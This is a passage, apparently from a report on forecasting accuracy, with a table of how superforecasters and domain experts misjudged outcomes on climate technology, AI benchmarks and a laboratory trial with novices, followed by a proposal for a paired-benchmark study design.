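| XPT hydrogen and carbon capture | Far too optimistic | Superforecasters, climate experts | Fits a lean towards one's own field |
| AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | About 7 points too low on average | No clear difference between shorter and longer timelines | A lean no longer helped, and the crowd missed the order of gains |
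| Laboratory trial with novices | 11 points too high for the group with AI | Superforecasters, biosecurity experts, virologists | Mostly different expectations of beginners |

The laboratory trial is the only case in which forecasters had to predict the same tasks both with and without AI. Comparing the two predictions showed that the virologists' large error had little to do with their view of AI. The XPT had no such pair of questions. A similar study of benchmarks could ask the same people about two equally difficult tests, one that AI companies were working hard on and one they were ignoring. Forecasters who tend to expect fast progress in general would give higher forecasts for both tests, while those who understood what drives progress would give a much higher forecast for the first than for the second.
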